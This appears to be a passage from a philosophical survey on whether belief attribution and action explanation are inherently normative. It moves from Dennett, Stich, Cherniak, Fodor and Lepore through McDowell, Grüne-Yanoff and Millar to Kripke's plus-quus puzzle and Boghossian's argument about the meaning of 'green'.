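Dennett's usual example was a chess-playing computer. One could predict its next move by tracing the electrical currents through the machine, which he called taking the physical stance. Someone who knew the program could take the design stance and work out what the program would do if nothing broke down. Most opponents know neither the wiring nor the program, so they take the intentional stance. They ask what move would be reasonable, given the information the computer has, and expect it to make that move. Dennett called anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict this way an intentional system.

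In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981), Stich quotes passages in which Dennett gave three rough principles for taking this stance. An intentional system has the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses, needs and history. It has the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs and the practical ways of meeting them. And it does what it would be rational to do, given those beliefs and desires. So to predict whether Ana will take her umbrella, we suppose that, having heard the forecast, she expects rain, that she would rather not get wet, and that she will act accordingly.

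Dennett added the idealisation that an intentional system believes everything that follows from its beliefs. He argued that attributing beliefs to something would otherwise yield no predictions. If Ana could expect rain, want to stay dry, know what umbrellas are for and still do something utterly stupid, then knowing her beliefs would not help us predict what she will do.

Stich replied that we attribute irrational thoughts to one another all the time. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change for a quarter, he assumes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he is a cheat or thinks quarters are worth 23 cents. When someone picks the wrong cards in Wason's task, we assume that she made a slip in reasoning, not that she misunderstood the instructions or wanted to fail. An astronaut who sends his craft into a spin may have known about a nearby asteroid, and even seen it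 through the window, but forgotten to allow for it. If beliefs had to be those of an ideally rational system, none of these explanations would make sense, and neither would psychologists' search for predictable errors in reasoning. Dennett accepted something close to this, writing that predicting lapses lies "in principle" beyond the intentional stance and that a rigorous account of them would have to come from the design or physical stance.

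Stich accepted that irrationality can prevent us from attributing beliefs to someone. He contrasted two imaginary factory employees. Oscar, a safety engineer, failed to halt an operation that led to an explosion. His data logically implied danger, but only by way of a theorem that nobody proved until six months later. We can easily say that Oscar believed the data but not what followed from them. Otto's job was to order an evacuation if a red light flashed. If he says that he had memorised this instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation, we can't accept his account and we look for a hidden motive. Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they believed, but we can imagine only Oscar's failure in ourselves.

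Stich drew from this an account of attribution that doesn't rely on norms. To say that someone believes that it will rain is to say that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "It will rain" sincerely. The states must be similar in the inferences they enter into, among other respects. We know that we make mistakes in arithmetic, so the boy's mistake doesn't stop us from attributing beliefs to him. But if someone's inferences are utterly unlike ours, we can't comfortably describe his states. On this view, which is close to Grandy's version of charity, we compare other people with ourselves rather than with an ideal.

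As a compromise, Dennett sometimes suggested starting from an ideally rational system and subtracting from it to allow for flaws such as poor memory or weak logic. But he worried that any fixed allowance for error would be arbitrary, like a chess rule permitting up to a certain number of illegal moves per game.

### Cohen's defence and Cherniak's minimum

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the British philosopher L. J. Cohen argued that no experiment could show ordinary people to be incompetent reasoners. In his view, the standard an experimenter uses to mark an answer wrong can come only from ordinary people's intuitions about which inferences are acceptable, organized into a system. But a psychologist has to rely on those same intuitions to describe people's underlying competence, meaning the rules they have mastered, however well they apply them on a given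 day. So the standard and the competence must match. Cohen compared this to grammar. Native speakers stumble and leave sentences unfinished, but it makes little sense to say that they are all wrong about the grammar of their own language. He attributed the errors found in experiments to lapses of performance, a lack of special training, or experimenters applying the wrong standard.

The drinking-age result seems to support Cohen, since students who failed with letters and numbers managed a rule of the same form about beer. But they may have relied on their knowledge of licensing laws rather than a general grasp of "if". Stich and Richard Nisbett had pointed out in 1980 that many people, even after thinking it over, accept the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of reds at roulette makes black more likely. If, as Cohen assumes, the standard comes from what people accept on reflection, then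 for these people the fallacy is good reasoning, which is hard to believe. Even if Cohen's argument succeeds, it is little use to a normativist. On his account, people are rational because the standard is derived from their own judgments, so the argument cannot show that they need to meet some independent standard in order to think at all.

Christopher Cherniak, an American philosopher, sought a position between perfect rationality and none. In an article of 1981 and a book of 1986, both called *Minimal Rationality*, he argued that a believer must make some, but not all, of the sound inferences that would seem useful to her, and must sometimes remove contradictions from her beliefs. He used a calculation to show why nobody could be required to do more. A set of beliefs can be checked for consistency with a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false, so 138 independent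 beliefs need 2¹³⁸ rows. A computer that could check each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would need more than twenty billion years, and any normal person has far more than 138 beliefs.

Cherniak's condition fits the experiments well. A student who gives the wrong answer about Linda makes thousands of sound inferences on the same day. The condition also avoids one half of Jackman's dilemma, because it doesn't single out particular inferences that every believer must make. Dennett's worry about chess still applies, since Cherniak gives no number for "some". But many useful conditions are vague. Some men are plainly bald, for example, though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

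### Fodor and Lepore on prediction

Fodor and Lepore doubted that even a minimum of rationality is built into the attribution of attitudes. Their chapter *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, adapted from a book of 1992, is directed at Dennett. They find four principles in his work, each of which he takes to hold necessarily:

- we represent a creature's beliefs as mostly true;
- we represent them as mostly coherent;
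- if we represent a creature as believing something, we represent it as believing whatever follows from that;
- we represent it as mostly wanting what would be good for it.

Dennett sometimes defended the first principle by appeal to evolution, arguing that a capacity for belief would have no survival value unless the beliefs were true. Stich had objected that false beliefs can be useful. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do well to treat every similar berry as poisonous, even if most are harmless. Fodor and Lepore add that even if the biology were right, the argument would show only that natural selection in fact gave us mostly true beliefs, not that a creature with mostly false beliefs is impossible.

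Fodor and Lepore consider the suggestion that beliefs are mostly true by definition. They respond by imagining a creature with "shmeliefs", which have the same causes, effects and truth conditions as beliefs, but whose definition doesn't require most of them to be true. Finding out that we have shmeliefs instead of beliefs would change very little, because we would still have states that are about the world and explain what we do. To rule out shmeliefs, Dennett would have to show that a state can't be true or false at all unless it belongs to a largely rational pattern. Davidson tried to show this with his account of radical interpretation, but that account depends on his assumption that a thinker must be interpretable.

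Fodor and Lepore also reject Dennett's claim that we can't predict people without assuming that they are rational. Knowing what people believe would still help us predict what they do if they drew the obvious conclusion only 87 per cent of the time. We also often predict failures. A chess player who notices that a friend always falls for a knight fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once, can set a trap. She can do this without knowing what is wrong with his planning, as long as the weakness is reliable. Nearly everyone sees the Moon as larger near the horizon, and we can confidently predict that a stranger will too, though psychologists don't agree about the cause. If there is a law that people in one mental state tend to go into another, we can use it whether or not the step is rational. Davidson denied that there are strict laws of this sort, but Fodor and Lepore need only laws that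 hold other things being equal. They also point out that his argument against psychological laws already depends on the principle of charity, so using it to defend that principle would be circular.

These examples show that we can predict what someone will think or do next without assuming that the step is rational. But each prediction starts from a mental state we have already attributed. To expect a friend to fall for the fork, we have to take him to be playing chess, to want to win and to know how the knight moves, and his other moves are our evidence for all this. Davidson's claim was about how we attribute these initial states. Fodor and Lepore object that nobody has given an argument that irrational steps are predictable only against a background of rationality. This is a fair criticism of Dennett, but the dispute with Davidson is still about whether the rational background is merely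 our evidence for someone's attitudes or part of what it is to have them.

### Rey and Wedgwood

In 2007 Georges Rey and Ralph Wedgwood debated the issue in a volume on controversies in the philosophy of mind. Rey's *Resisting normativism in psychology* defines normativism as the claim that any adequate theory of intentional states involves considerations of value that the natural sciences don't essentially need. If this were true, we couldn't settle whether someone thinks that fish sleep without judging how good or rational she is, though we can find out whether fish sleep without any such judgement. Rey wants psychology to keep intentional states without making these judgements.

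Wedgwood's *Normativism defended* (2007) starts from concepts. Jonathan Cohen (not the L. J. Cohen of 1981), who edited the volume with Brian McLaughlin, writes in its *Introduction* that Wedgwood thinks two things make a concept the concept it is. One is its correctness condition, which is what it contributes to the truth of the thoughts that contain it. The other is a set of basic principles about which uses of it are rational. For the concept "and", these include the principle that it is rational to infer P from "P and Q", but not "P and Q" from P alone.

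Wedgwood argues that people can have a concept even if they reason as badly as the experiments suggest, because having a concept requires only a disposition to follow its basic principles, and other factors can block a disposition. A wine glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if someone dropped it. Similarly, a person may be disposed to reason well with "and" but fail to do so when she is tired, distracted or misled. Even a philosopher who rejects some law of logic on theoretical grounds can keep the general disposition to follow it.

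The Linda problem is a good test because the students appear to violate the principle that Wedgwood uses as his example, though they don't quite do so. If someone told them that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist, they would surely agree that she was a bank teller. They go wrong when they compare probabilities, where the description of Linda makes the feminist bank teller seem a better fit. Changing how the question is asked can weaken this influence. In Tversky and Kahneman's similar question about men with heart attacks, the error rate was 65 per cent when they asked for percentages and 25 per cent when they asked how many out of a hundred men fell into each group. So it is reasonable to say that, in this case, something interferes with a disposition that people have.

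Wedgwood needs independent evidence that something blocked a person's rational disposition, just as we can find the foam that protects a glass without dropping the glass. If the only evidence is that she reasoned badly, no amount of bad reasoning could count against his view. And people who repeatedly make the same mistake seem to have a disposition to make it, so he must explain why the good disposition belongs to the concept and the bad one doesn't.

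According to Cohen's summary, Rey complains that nobody has given a serious account of which norms go with which concepts, and that large parts of our mental life don't seem to be subject to rational norms at all. He also doubts that our intuitions about inferences reveal what concepts are. Even if everyone finds it impossible to doubt the step from "P and Q" to P, this might show only that the habit is deeply ingrained, as Quine had suggested in another context.

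In *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, a thesis that Rey supervised, Gibson (2010) takes up the point about the unruly parts of the mind by considering modules, roughly components of the mind that work separately from the rest. He describes one modelled on Freud's id, which responds to a wish by representing it as fulfilled. Freud doesn't have to be right for the argument to work, because Davidson's thesis is meant to hold of any possible mind. A module that had attitudes and was thoroughly irrational would refute it even if no human being had one. Wedgwood can reply that his principles concern what a person thinks, not what happens in parts of her mind. Gibson disputes such replies, but his example is better evidence that a thinker can contain irrational states than that a thinker could have only irrational states.

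### Is the minimum a norm?

Even if nobody can have beliefs without some minimum of rationality, that minimum might be a condition on being a thinker rather than a rule for thinkers to follow, just as having three sides is a condition on being a triangle. In a 1997 work that Müller quotes in *Minimal Rationality*, Rey compared idealised rationality with Boyle's idealised gases. Physicists describe how an ideal gas behaves without implying that real gases ought to behave that way.

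Müller thinks the answer depends on what kind of rationality the minimum consists in. He develops his view from Ronald de Sousa's principle that every attitude must be rational under some true description, which he interprets in two ways.

On the structural reading, the minimum is coherence. For example, rationality requires that if Ana believes that it is raining and that the streets are wet when it rains, she also believes that the streets are wet. The requirement takes wide scope, so she can also meet it by giving up one of the first two beliefs. Müller argues that it is hard to see how such a requirement could give Ana a reason to do anything. A reason for a belief has to bear on whether the belief is true. Believing that the streets are wet would make Ana's beliefs more coherent, but that is no evidence that the streets are wet. So if the minimum is coherence, Rey's comparison with gases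 may be right.

On the other reading, the minimum is that the person responds to reasons. Every attitude has what de Sousa calls a formal object: truth for belief, goodness for desire and danger for fear. Müller proposes that a state counts as a belief only if the person holds it because its content seems true to her. He points out how odd it would be to say "She believes that it is raining, but not because it seems to her in any way true". In this sense every belief is a response to an apparent reason, however poor it may be in other respects.

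An apparent reason may not be a real one, so Müller needs a further step to reach a norm. He imagines Gerhard, the leader of an underground band in East Germany. A man claiming to be from the secret police offers Gerhard permission to travel if he will inform on the other musicians, and Gerhard agrees. The man is really a band member in disguise, testing his loyalty. Gerhard has betrayed nobody to the police, but he has still done wrong because he failed to respect his friendships. Müller suggests that we should respect truth and goodness in a similar way, which gives us a real reason to respond to whatever looks true or good to us. This is the weakest part of his case, and he partly concedes this when he says that it depends on a contested view about values. We blame Gerhard because he owed something to his friends, but it isn't obvious that we owe anything to the truth about, for example,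 the weather.

If Müller is right, the minimum can be a norm even though no belief falls below it. Ana can't believe something that doesn't seem true to her, but she can ignore a reason by looking at a soaking street and failing to believe that it has rained. The experiments don't threaten this minimum, because the students who answered wrongly about Linda gave the answer that seemed true to them. But it is much less than Davidson wanted, because each of a person's beliefs could meet it even if they made no sense together.

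## McDowell on explaining people by what they ought to think and do, 1985 onward

Davidson asked what an interpreter must assume about a stranger to attribute beliefs to him. In "Functionalism and Anomalous Monism" (1985), McDowell examined how we use such attributions to explain why people think and act as they do. He held that these explanations appeal to norms of rationality, and that this makes them different in kind from explanations in natural science.

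### Two ways of explaining the umbrella

In the central passage, quoted in *Causality in a McDowellian World* (McKay 2014), McDowell says that beliefs and desires have their "proper home" in explanations that make sense of a thought or action by showing it to be, or to "approximate to being", what rationality demands. He contrasts this with explaining an event as an instance of what generally happens.

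If we explain why Ana carries an umbrella by what people with her belief and desire generally do, the explanation doesn't depend on that pattern making sense. Suppose people who expect rain usually hum. If Ana hummed this morning, we could explain it by her expecting rain, though we would have no idea what humming has to do with expecting rain.

McDowell's other way of explaining why Ana took the umbrella is to point out that it would keep her dry, so taking it was the sensible thing to do. We don't need to know what other people do. We would understand why she took it even if she owned the only umbrella in town.

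The word "approximate" allows for people who fall short. If Ana expected rain because of her horoscope, she ought not to have expected it, but given that she did, taking the umbrella still made sense. If she forgot the umbrella, she saw nothing in favour of leaving it at home, and we have to explain her leaving it by what generally happens to people in a hurry.

Scientists also reason about their explanations. A meteorologist, for example, can justify her claim that a cold front brought the rain. McKay stresses that McDowell locates the difference between explaining nature and explaining people in what is being explained. Relations of justification hold among our statements about nature, but not among the natural events they describe. When we explain why Ana took the umbrella, she had reasons for taking it, in addition to our reasons for the explanation.

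Some earlier philosophers had denied that reasons are causes at all. Pedrini, Millar and colleagues (2007), in *Symposium on Understanding People*, describe one argument for this. A woman with a train to catch raises her arm to hail a taxi. Her reasons make sense of the gesture, but she could have had the same reasons and done something else, whereas a cause supposedly makes its effect necessary. McDowell doesn't deny that reasons are causes. McKay attributes to him the common-sense view that mental states cause things.

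### Loar's list and McDowell's reply

In 1985 McDowell argued against Loar, the functionalist with fifteen logical constraints on belief. A functionalist can accept that attitudes form a rational pattern and then try to describe the pattern in terms of causes. Roughly, he would first list all the principles that link beliefs and desires with perceptions, actions and one another. For example, one principle might be that someone who believes it will rain, believes that umbrellas keep rain off and wants to stay dry tends to take an umbrella. Then he would replace the mental terms with placeholders, so that someone in states A, B and C tends to take an umbrella. The belief that it will rain is whatever state occupies A's place in the whole network. Since a brain state could occupy that place, a physical system could have the entire rational pattern, and explaining people by their reasons would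 be a case of explaining events by what generally happens.

McDowell replied that nobody could finish listing what rationality requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took it to include much more than deductive logic, such as weighing evidence, acting on everything one takes into account, and wanting things that are worth wanting. We can also discover that we were wrong about what it requires. McDowell wrote that when we finally understand someone who had puzzled us, we may become convinced that our own "conception of rationality needed correcting".

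For example, suppose Ana walks home in the rain with a friend who has no umbrella. Ana's umbrella is big enough for only one person, so she carries it closed. Her husband thinks this is silly, because getting wet herself doesn't keep her friend dry. Later he comes to see that sharing someone's discomfort can be worth doing even when it doesn't relieve it. If he had written down his principles of rationality the day before, he would have left this one out. McDowell's thesis is that rationality is uncodifiable. He thinks nobody can anticipate every such correction, so any finite list of principles will capture at most what somebody currently takes rationality to be.

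### Does uncodifiability matter?

The encyclopedia objects that when we come to understand someone, the simpler explanation is usually that we have learned more about them. Perhaps the husband has only found out that Ana cared more about keeping her friend company than about staying dry. His old principles already allowed for people who act on their strongest desire. Davidson, too, stressed that new evidence can make us revise an interpretation, and did not suggest that our standards change.

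McDowell could answer that the husband might have known all along what Ana wanted and still not have seen the point of it, which does seem to happen. But even if our grasp of rationality changes, it might still be possible to state completely what rationality requires. Physicists have corrected their laws many times, and we don't infer from this that the physical world has no exact laws. The encyclopedia notes that McDowell's argument supports the claim that our grasp can change, while it is unclear whether he also means that rational principles always have exceptions, and neither claim implies the other.

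What people ought to do also differs from what they will do. Even if no set of principles settles what Ana ought to do in every situation, exact psychological laws might still govern what she will do. Similarly, even if there is no formula for a good poem, someone might be able to predict a poet's next line. The encyclopedia concludes that uncodifiability is "a red herring" in the argument for mental anomalism. That leaves a contrast, which McDowell shares with Kim, between rational relations that hold necessarily and physical relations that merely happen to hold.

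McDowell has a better answer to Loar. A list of what people actually do, mistakes included, would not distinguish Ana's good inferences from her bad ones, so it would leave out what makes her actions intelligible. But this answer assumes that we make actions intelligible by comparing them with what people ought to do. Loar could deny that, and the uncodifiability thesis gives him no independent reason to accept it.

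If explanations by reasons are special, it is because they involve norms, whether or not anyone can write the norms down. Uncodifiability by itself would not show that minds are special. Probably no finite list of measurements captures what makes a face look like Ana's grandmother's, yet we don't need a special kind of explanation for the shape of a face. The rules of chess do fit on a page, but whether a move is legal is still not a question about how players generally move.

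McDowell's view also faces a difficulty that Davidson's does not. Davidson holds that a thinker must be committed to the norms that govern her and must mostly live up to them. McDowell thinks that rational norms can apply to people whose psychology doesn't reflect them, and that some of these norms depend on empirical discovery. The encyclopedia raises the concern that his kind of explanation would then be compatible with people never thinking as they ought. McDowell's word "approximate" seems intended to prevent this, but he doesn't explain how close people must come to thinking as they ought, or why they must.

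### Davidson's ideal and Sellars's space of reasons

In *The Constitutive Ideal of Rationality*, McDowell (1998) connects Davidson with the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Sellars wrote in 1956 that to call a state knowledge is to place it "in the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. For example, a thermometer and Ana, who has just read it, both register that it is twelve degrees, but only Ana can say how she knows.

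McDowell argues that Sellars's space of reasons includes every state that involves concepts and is about something, which is close to what Davidson meant by the mental. Sellars seems to be talking only about knowledge, and Richard Rorty, who admired both him and Davidson, took him to mean that whether someone knows something depends on who wins the argument. McDowell objects that Sellars used "epistemic" much more broadly, applying it to something's looking red and even to the phrase "thinking of a celestial city". Someone who thinks of a celestial city doesn't thereby know anything, but her thought has a content. McDowell finds a precedent in Kant, who he thinks was less concerned with knowledge than with how a thought can have an object at all.

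Rorty wished that Davidson had never claimed that mental concepts are irreducible in a special way, because he feared the claim would revive the old puzzle of how minds fit into the world. McDowell thinks we need the claim to see where the puzzle came from. As natural science matured, scientists stopped reading nature as a text with a meaning and looked for regularities instead. On a common reading, Descartes sensed that the mind was special but took it to be a special part of what scientists study. He wanted mechanisms that would serve as justification, and since no part of matter could do that, he placed them in an immaterial substance. If McDowell is right, Descartes had noticed a second way of understanding things, which does not require a second substance.

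This diagnosis of Descartes's mistake is plausible if there are two ways of understanding things, but it isn't evidence that there are. Loar also rejected immaterial minds, and he would say that Descartes went wrong by supposing that a mind couldn't consist of ordinary causes.

McDowell rejects Davidson's appeal to Quine's thesis that interpretation is indeterminate, because he thinks the appeal suggests that making sense of people is less factual than studying nature. In his view, both are ways of finding out how things are. When Ana's husband works out why she kept her umbrella closed, he discovers something about her, and he could have got it wrong.

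McDowell gives up little by dropping indeterminacy, since Davidson had conceded that mental anomalism doesn't depend on it. McDowell's further claim that truth is "unproblematically normative" for making assertions matters more for normativism. He means that it is correct to assert "Snow is white" only if snow is white. Glüer and Wikforss deny that correctness conditions are normative in this way, and McDowell doesn't argue at length that they are.

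### What Ana sees through the window

In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell also disagreed with Davidson about perception. Davidson thought that only a belief can justify a belief, because justification is a logical relation and a sensation has no propositional content. On his view, when Ana looks out and sees rain, her sensations cause her to believe that it is raining, but only the belief's fit with her other beliefs could justify it. McDowell complained that this gives us "exculpations where we wanted justifications". If a sensation merely caused Ana's belief, perhaps we couldn't blame her for it, but she would have no reason to hold it.

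McDowell held that experience already involves concepts. When nothing misleads Ana, she sees that it is raining, which is also something she can believe, so what she sees can be her reason for believing it. A belief about the weather must be correct or incorrect depending on the weather, and McDowell couldn't see how it could be except through experience. He argued that if experience gave Ana no reasons, her state would lack justification and wouldn't even be about rain.

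Lynch (2017), in *Triangular Normativity?*, finds a gap in this argument. Whether Ana's belief is correct depends on the weather, but it doesn't follow that the weather must give her a reason for the belief, or that norms apply to her belief because of how it is related to the weather. Davidson had another explanation of why norms apply, which he called triangulation. On his view, a solitary creature would respond causally to its surroundings just as we do, but its responses would be correct or incorrect only once it began communicating with others. Lynch thinks that triangulation fails too, but that McDowell's argument against Davidson was incomplete because McDowell hadn't shown this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts McDowell among the critics who think that Davidson's argument for anomalous monism is inconsistent with his rejection of the division between a conceptual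 scheme and raw input from the senses.

### Second nature

In *Mind and World*, McDowell argues that nature includes more than the "realm of law", his name for what we understand by seeing how things conform to natural laws. Reasons can therefore be part of nature even if those laws leave no room for them. Ana had to learn to treat a forecast as a reason. In learning to talk, she learned to ask why, to give reasons and to give up claims she couldn't defend. McDowell calls this upbringing *Bildung*, a German word for education or formation, and he calls the resulting abilities second nature. The idea comes from Aristotle, who thought that a good upbringing enables people to recognise ethical demands they would otherwise miss.

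In a passage that Macdonald quotes, McDowell compares becoming responsive to reasons with developing secondary sexual characteristics. Both belong to normal human maturation, and neither is "spooky". He also accepts that second nature depends on the capacities of an ordinary human body. As McKay explains, McDowell allows for a physiological account of what underlies thought. But he opposes what he calls bald naturalism, the attempt to redescribe the space of reasons without normative concepts.

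The comparison with puberty makes it easier to believe that responsiveness to reasons is natural, but it doesn't help to show that science can't explain this responsiveness, since biologists explain puberty very well. Macdonald similarly points out that McDowell grants other animals a second nature, and that scientists study how animals acquire learned behaviour. If human upbringing is so similar, Macdonald asks, why shouldn't science study it too? Others doubt that there was ever a special difficulty. For instance, Papineau (1999) argues in *Normativity and Judgement* that norms pose no problem for naturalists that is peculiar to judgement.

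### Explaining people who reason badly

We often explain what people do by showing how they went wrong. In *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, Grüne-Yanoff (2008) uses three such cases to argue against McDowell, Davidson and Dennett.

The first is Wason's card problem, in which many people turn over only the card that matches the "if" part of the rule. We can explain this by supposing that they reason from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", but not from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p".

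In another case, someone sees that something is so and sincerely denies it. In an adapted version of the example, a father looks at a black sky on the morning of his daughter's outdoor wedding and announces that it won't rain. He believes rain would ruin the wedding, and he can't bear the thought of that. Once we know this, we understand him, though nobody thinks this is a good way to form beliefs about the weather.

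The remaining case comes from a historical study. In southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the share of mothers who never breastfed differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and the number of infant deaths varied with it. Parents could presumably have noticed that more babies died in some places than in others. A woman who moved to Bavaria from the north faced condemnation and threats when she breastfed there, so giving in might have been reasonable for her. But such pressure seems to have been rare, and Grüne-Yanoff infers that most mothers simply copied those around them.

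In each case, according to Grüne-Yanoff, we explain people by their attitudes without showing that they thought or acted as they ought. We need only an inference rule that takes us from those attitudes to what we are explaining. The rule must be general, and it must not let us infer any statement from any other. The logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", that does allow this, because from "p" one may infer "p tonk q", and from "p tonk q" one may infer "q". These requirements are norms, but they apply to the person giving the explanation, who ought to construct a usable theory. Theories in physics must meet similar requirements, so Grüne-Yanoff sees no reason to think that the social sciences need a special kind of explanation.

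Grüne-Yanoff extends the point to preferences. Davidson thought that circular preferences, like those of the students choosing records, undermine the idea of preferring one thing to another. Grüne-Yanoff replies that Thomas Schwartz showed in 1972 how to derive choices systematically from such preferences.

### How McDowell might reply

A defender of McDowell can point out that all three examples come fairly close to good reasoning. The people with the cards make one valid inference and miss another. Copying other parents is usually a sensible way to learn how to look after a baby. Even the father's thinking has the form of a valid argument, though he mistakenly uses a wish where he needs a belief: if it rains, the wedding will be ruined; the wedding will not be ruined; so it won't rain.

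Suppose a man concludes that seven is a lucky number whenever he expects something he dislikes. His rule is general, starts from his attitudes, and doesn't let him infer just anything, so it meets Grüne-Yanoff's conditions. Yet if someone told us that he thinks seven is lucky because he expects rain, we would be as puzzled as before. We could predict what he will think, but we wouldn't understand why it made sense to him. This suggests that the father makes sense to us because he is doing something like reasoning well, as McDowell's "approximate" would lead us to expect.

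Grüne-Yanoff replies that there are no norms for ranking bad reasoning. Someone who regularly argues from "if p then q" and "q" to "p" is no more rational, he says, than someone who follows no rule at all, but we can explain only the person who follows a rule. That seems too strict, since such an argument can give some support to its conclusion. Stich's account of attribution gives the critic a better reply. Perhaps we understand the father because we are prone to wishful thinking ourselves, and don't understand the other man because we never think as he does. The two examples can't show whether intelligibility depends on resemblance to good reasoning or to our own.

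G. F. Schueler argues that someone who acts for a reason must take that reason to count in favour of what she does. Brewer (1995), in *Mental Causation*, similarly argues that learning to infer "q" from "if p then q" and "p" involves some understanding of why the argument is valid. Grüne-Yanoff answers that what a person takes to be a good reason is just a fact about her, which an explainer can report without agreeing that the reason is good.

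He is right that we needn't endorse other people's reasons to explain what they do. But to report that Ana took the forecast to count in favour of bringing an umbrella, we have to understand what it is for one thing to count in favour of another. Explanations by reasons would then be normative in Laurier's weaker sense, because they involve a normative concept, even though they don't imply that Ana ought to have done anything. Grüne-Yanoff also doubts that people always see their reasons this way. He describes a man called Hans who has elegant table manners because he wants to seem sophisticated, but has never thought of this as a reason.

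### Millar's alternative

Alan Millar tried to keep the normative element while accepting that explanations by reasons are causal and rely on generalisations. He summarises his book *Understanding People* (2004) in the symposium by Pedrini and colleagues. If Ana's belief and desire caused her to take the umbrella, and people with such attitudes tend to do so, Millar still has to explain what we add by saying that taking it made sense.

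His answer concerns how we know the generalisations. Suppose we are watching a football match. We can see where the ball is and who is free to receive a pass, and we know the players can see this too. So we expect a defender to run back and cover an opponent, though we know nothing about him personally. We expect this because it makes sense given the rules and the aim of the game, not because we have studied how often defenders do it. Millar thinks we understand people in general this way, through norms that they themselves recognise.

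He calls the basic norms commitments. If Ana believes that it is raining and that rain makes the streets wet, she is committed to believing that the streets are wet. The commitment takes wide scope, so she can also satisfy it by giving up one of her first two beliefs. It requires only that she not keep both while denying that the streets are wet or suspending judgement about it. She does nothing wrong if she never considers the streets, and she does not have to believe everything that follows from her beliefs, which would be impossible.

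Intentions also bring commitments, and Millar argues that this is part of what an intention is. A man who knows he is irritable could, perhaps foolishly, decide to do nothing about it and watch to see what his temper makes him do. He couldn't treat his own intention to visit his brother that way, as if it were an open question whether it required anything of him. Millar thinks he could if the intention were only a set of dispositions. So intending is more like promising, which also brings a commitment. Nobody can intend to do something without incurring a commitment to do what it takes.

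The example shows that people treat their intentions as committing them. A dispositionalist might reply that treating an intention this way is one of the dispositions that make it up, and doesn't show that the person is really committed, just as the father's confidence doesn't show that it won't rain. Millar also needs the claim that people are right to regard themselves as committed.

Grüne-Yanoff's examples are less of a problem for Millar's account of explanation than for McDowell's. If norms are only our usual way of reaching generalisations about people, there can be other ways, and Millar argues that explanation by reasons has limits. But a critic could then treat rationality as a convenient first guess. Grüne-Yanoff quotes the economist Colin Camerer, who recommends starting with what standard game theory predicts and extending the theory when people behave differently. Millar's football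 players do not fit this picture, because they know the rules and are trying to follow them. The German mothers may also have been following a rule, though it was a local custom rather than a requirement of rationality.

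## Whether a correctness condition implies an obligation, 1989 onward

McDowell thought it obvious that truth is a norm for assertion. Other philosophers have tried to derive such a norm from the mere fact that words have meanings. Their argument developed from a puzzle that the American philosopher Saul Kripke published in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein.

### Plus and quus

Suppose Ana has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone asks her what 68 + 57 is, and she answers "125". Kripke imagined a sceptic who suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus. The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and otherwise it is 5. Ana's past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. So if she wants to keep using "plus" with the same meaning, perhaps she should answer "5". The sceptic asks what fact about her shows that she meant addition.

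It doesn't help if Ana once gave herself a rule for adding, because the sceptic can ask what she meant by the words in the rule. A more promising answer is that she was already disposed to say "125" if asked. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, sets out Kripke's two objections to this answer. First, Ana's dispositions are finite, whereas addition has a right answer for every pair of numbers, including numbers too long for her to read in a lifetime. Second, a disposition concerns only what she will say, whereas Kripke held that the relation between meaning and future action is "normative, not descriptive". If Ana means addition, she should answer "125", even if she is so tired that she would say "115".

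Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means by a word. Philosophers who rejected this conclusion often kept the claim about what a speaker should say. But the example of tired Ana doesn't establish that claim. If she meant whatever function matched her dispositions, "115" would be the right answer for her, and she could never make a mistake. A theory of meaning must avoid this result, perhaps by considering only what she would say under ideal conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this problem has little to do with norms. A theory can allow for false answers without implying that anyone ought to avoid them.

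Kripke also made his "should" conditional. *What is the Normativity of Meaning?*, by Whiting, quotes him as writing that he should answer "125" if he intends to accord with his past meaning. That looks like an instrumental ought, and normativists need an ought that doesn't depend on what the speaker intends.

### From "correct" to "ought"

Boghossian's paper seemed to provide one. His example was the word "green", and later writers usually spell out the argument in two steps:

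1. If "green" means green for a speaker, then it is correct for her to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
2. So, if "green" means green for her, she ought to apply "green" only to green things.

To apply the word "green" to something is to assert that it is green, so asking whether it is green does not count as applying the word. The second step includes the word "only" because nobody could call every green thing green. Boghossian wrote that the meaning of "green" implies "normative truths" about a speaker's behaviour, such as that her use of the word is correct for some objects and not for others.

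Whiting, who defends the argument, adds that other considerations can outweigh this obligation. For example, if calling a blue thing "red" is the only way to save your children's lives, you should do it. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that the supposed obligation is weaker than that. If two friends talk nonsense at a bus stop to pass the time, and neither cares whether what they say is true, it is hard to see what obligation they are breaking. According to the encyclopedia, Whiting answers that they do break one, though not a serious one.

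Claudine Verheggen suggested a compromise. Facts about meaning, like facts about the weather, bear on what we should do only in combination with our desires. But in her view facts about meaning have a closer tie to action, because whenever someone intends to say something meaningful, those facts determine how she should do so, whatever else she wants. According to the encyclopedia, the two cases may not differ, since some people don't mind getting wet, and someone may want to say something meaningful without minding whether it is correct.

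### Two uses of "correct"

Both sides accept the first step of the argument. Glüer, Wikforss, Hattiangadi and others deny that the second follows. They say that "correct" has a normative use and a non-normative one, and that in the first step it only distinguishes true applications of "green" from false ones. For example, if visitors to a fair guess how many sweets are in a jar, one guess may be correct and the rest incorrect, but the visitors who guessed wrong have not done anything they ought not to have done.

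Normativists reply that "correct" is a normative word in ordinary speech. Glüer and Wikforss point out that dictionaries list both normative and non-normative uses, and they have asked normativists for a further argument. Whiting, whom Gilaitis quotes, complains that the anti-normativists have only reported their own intuitions.

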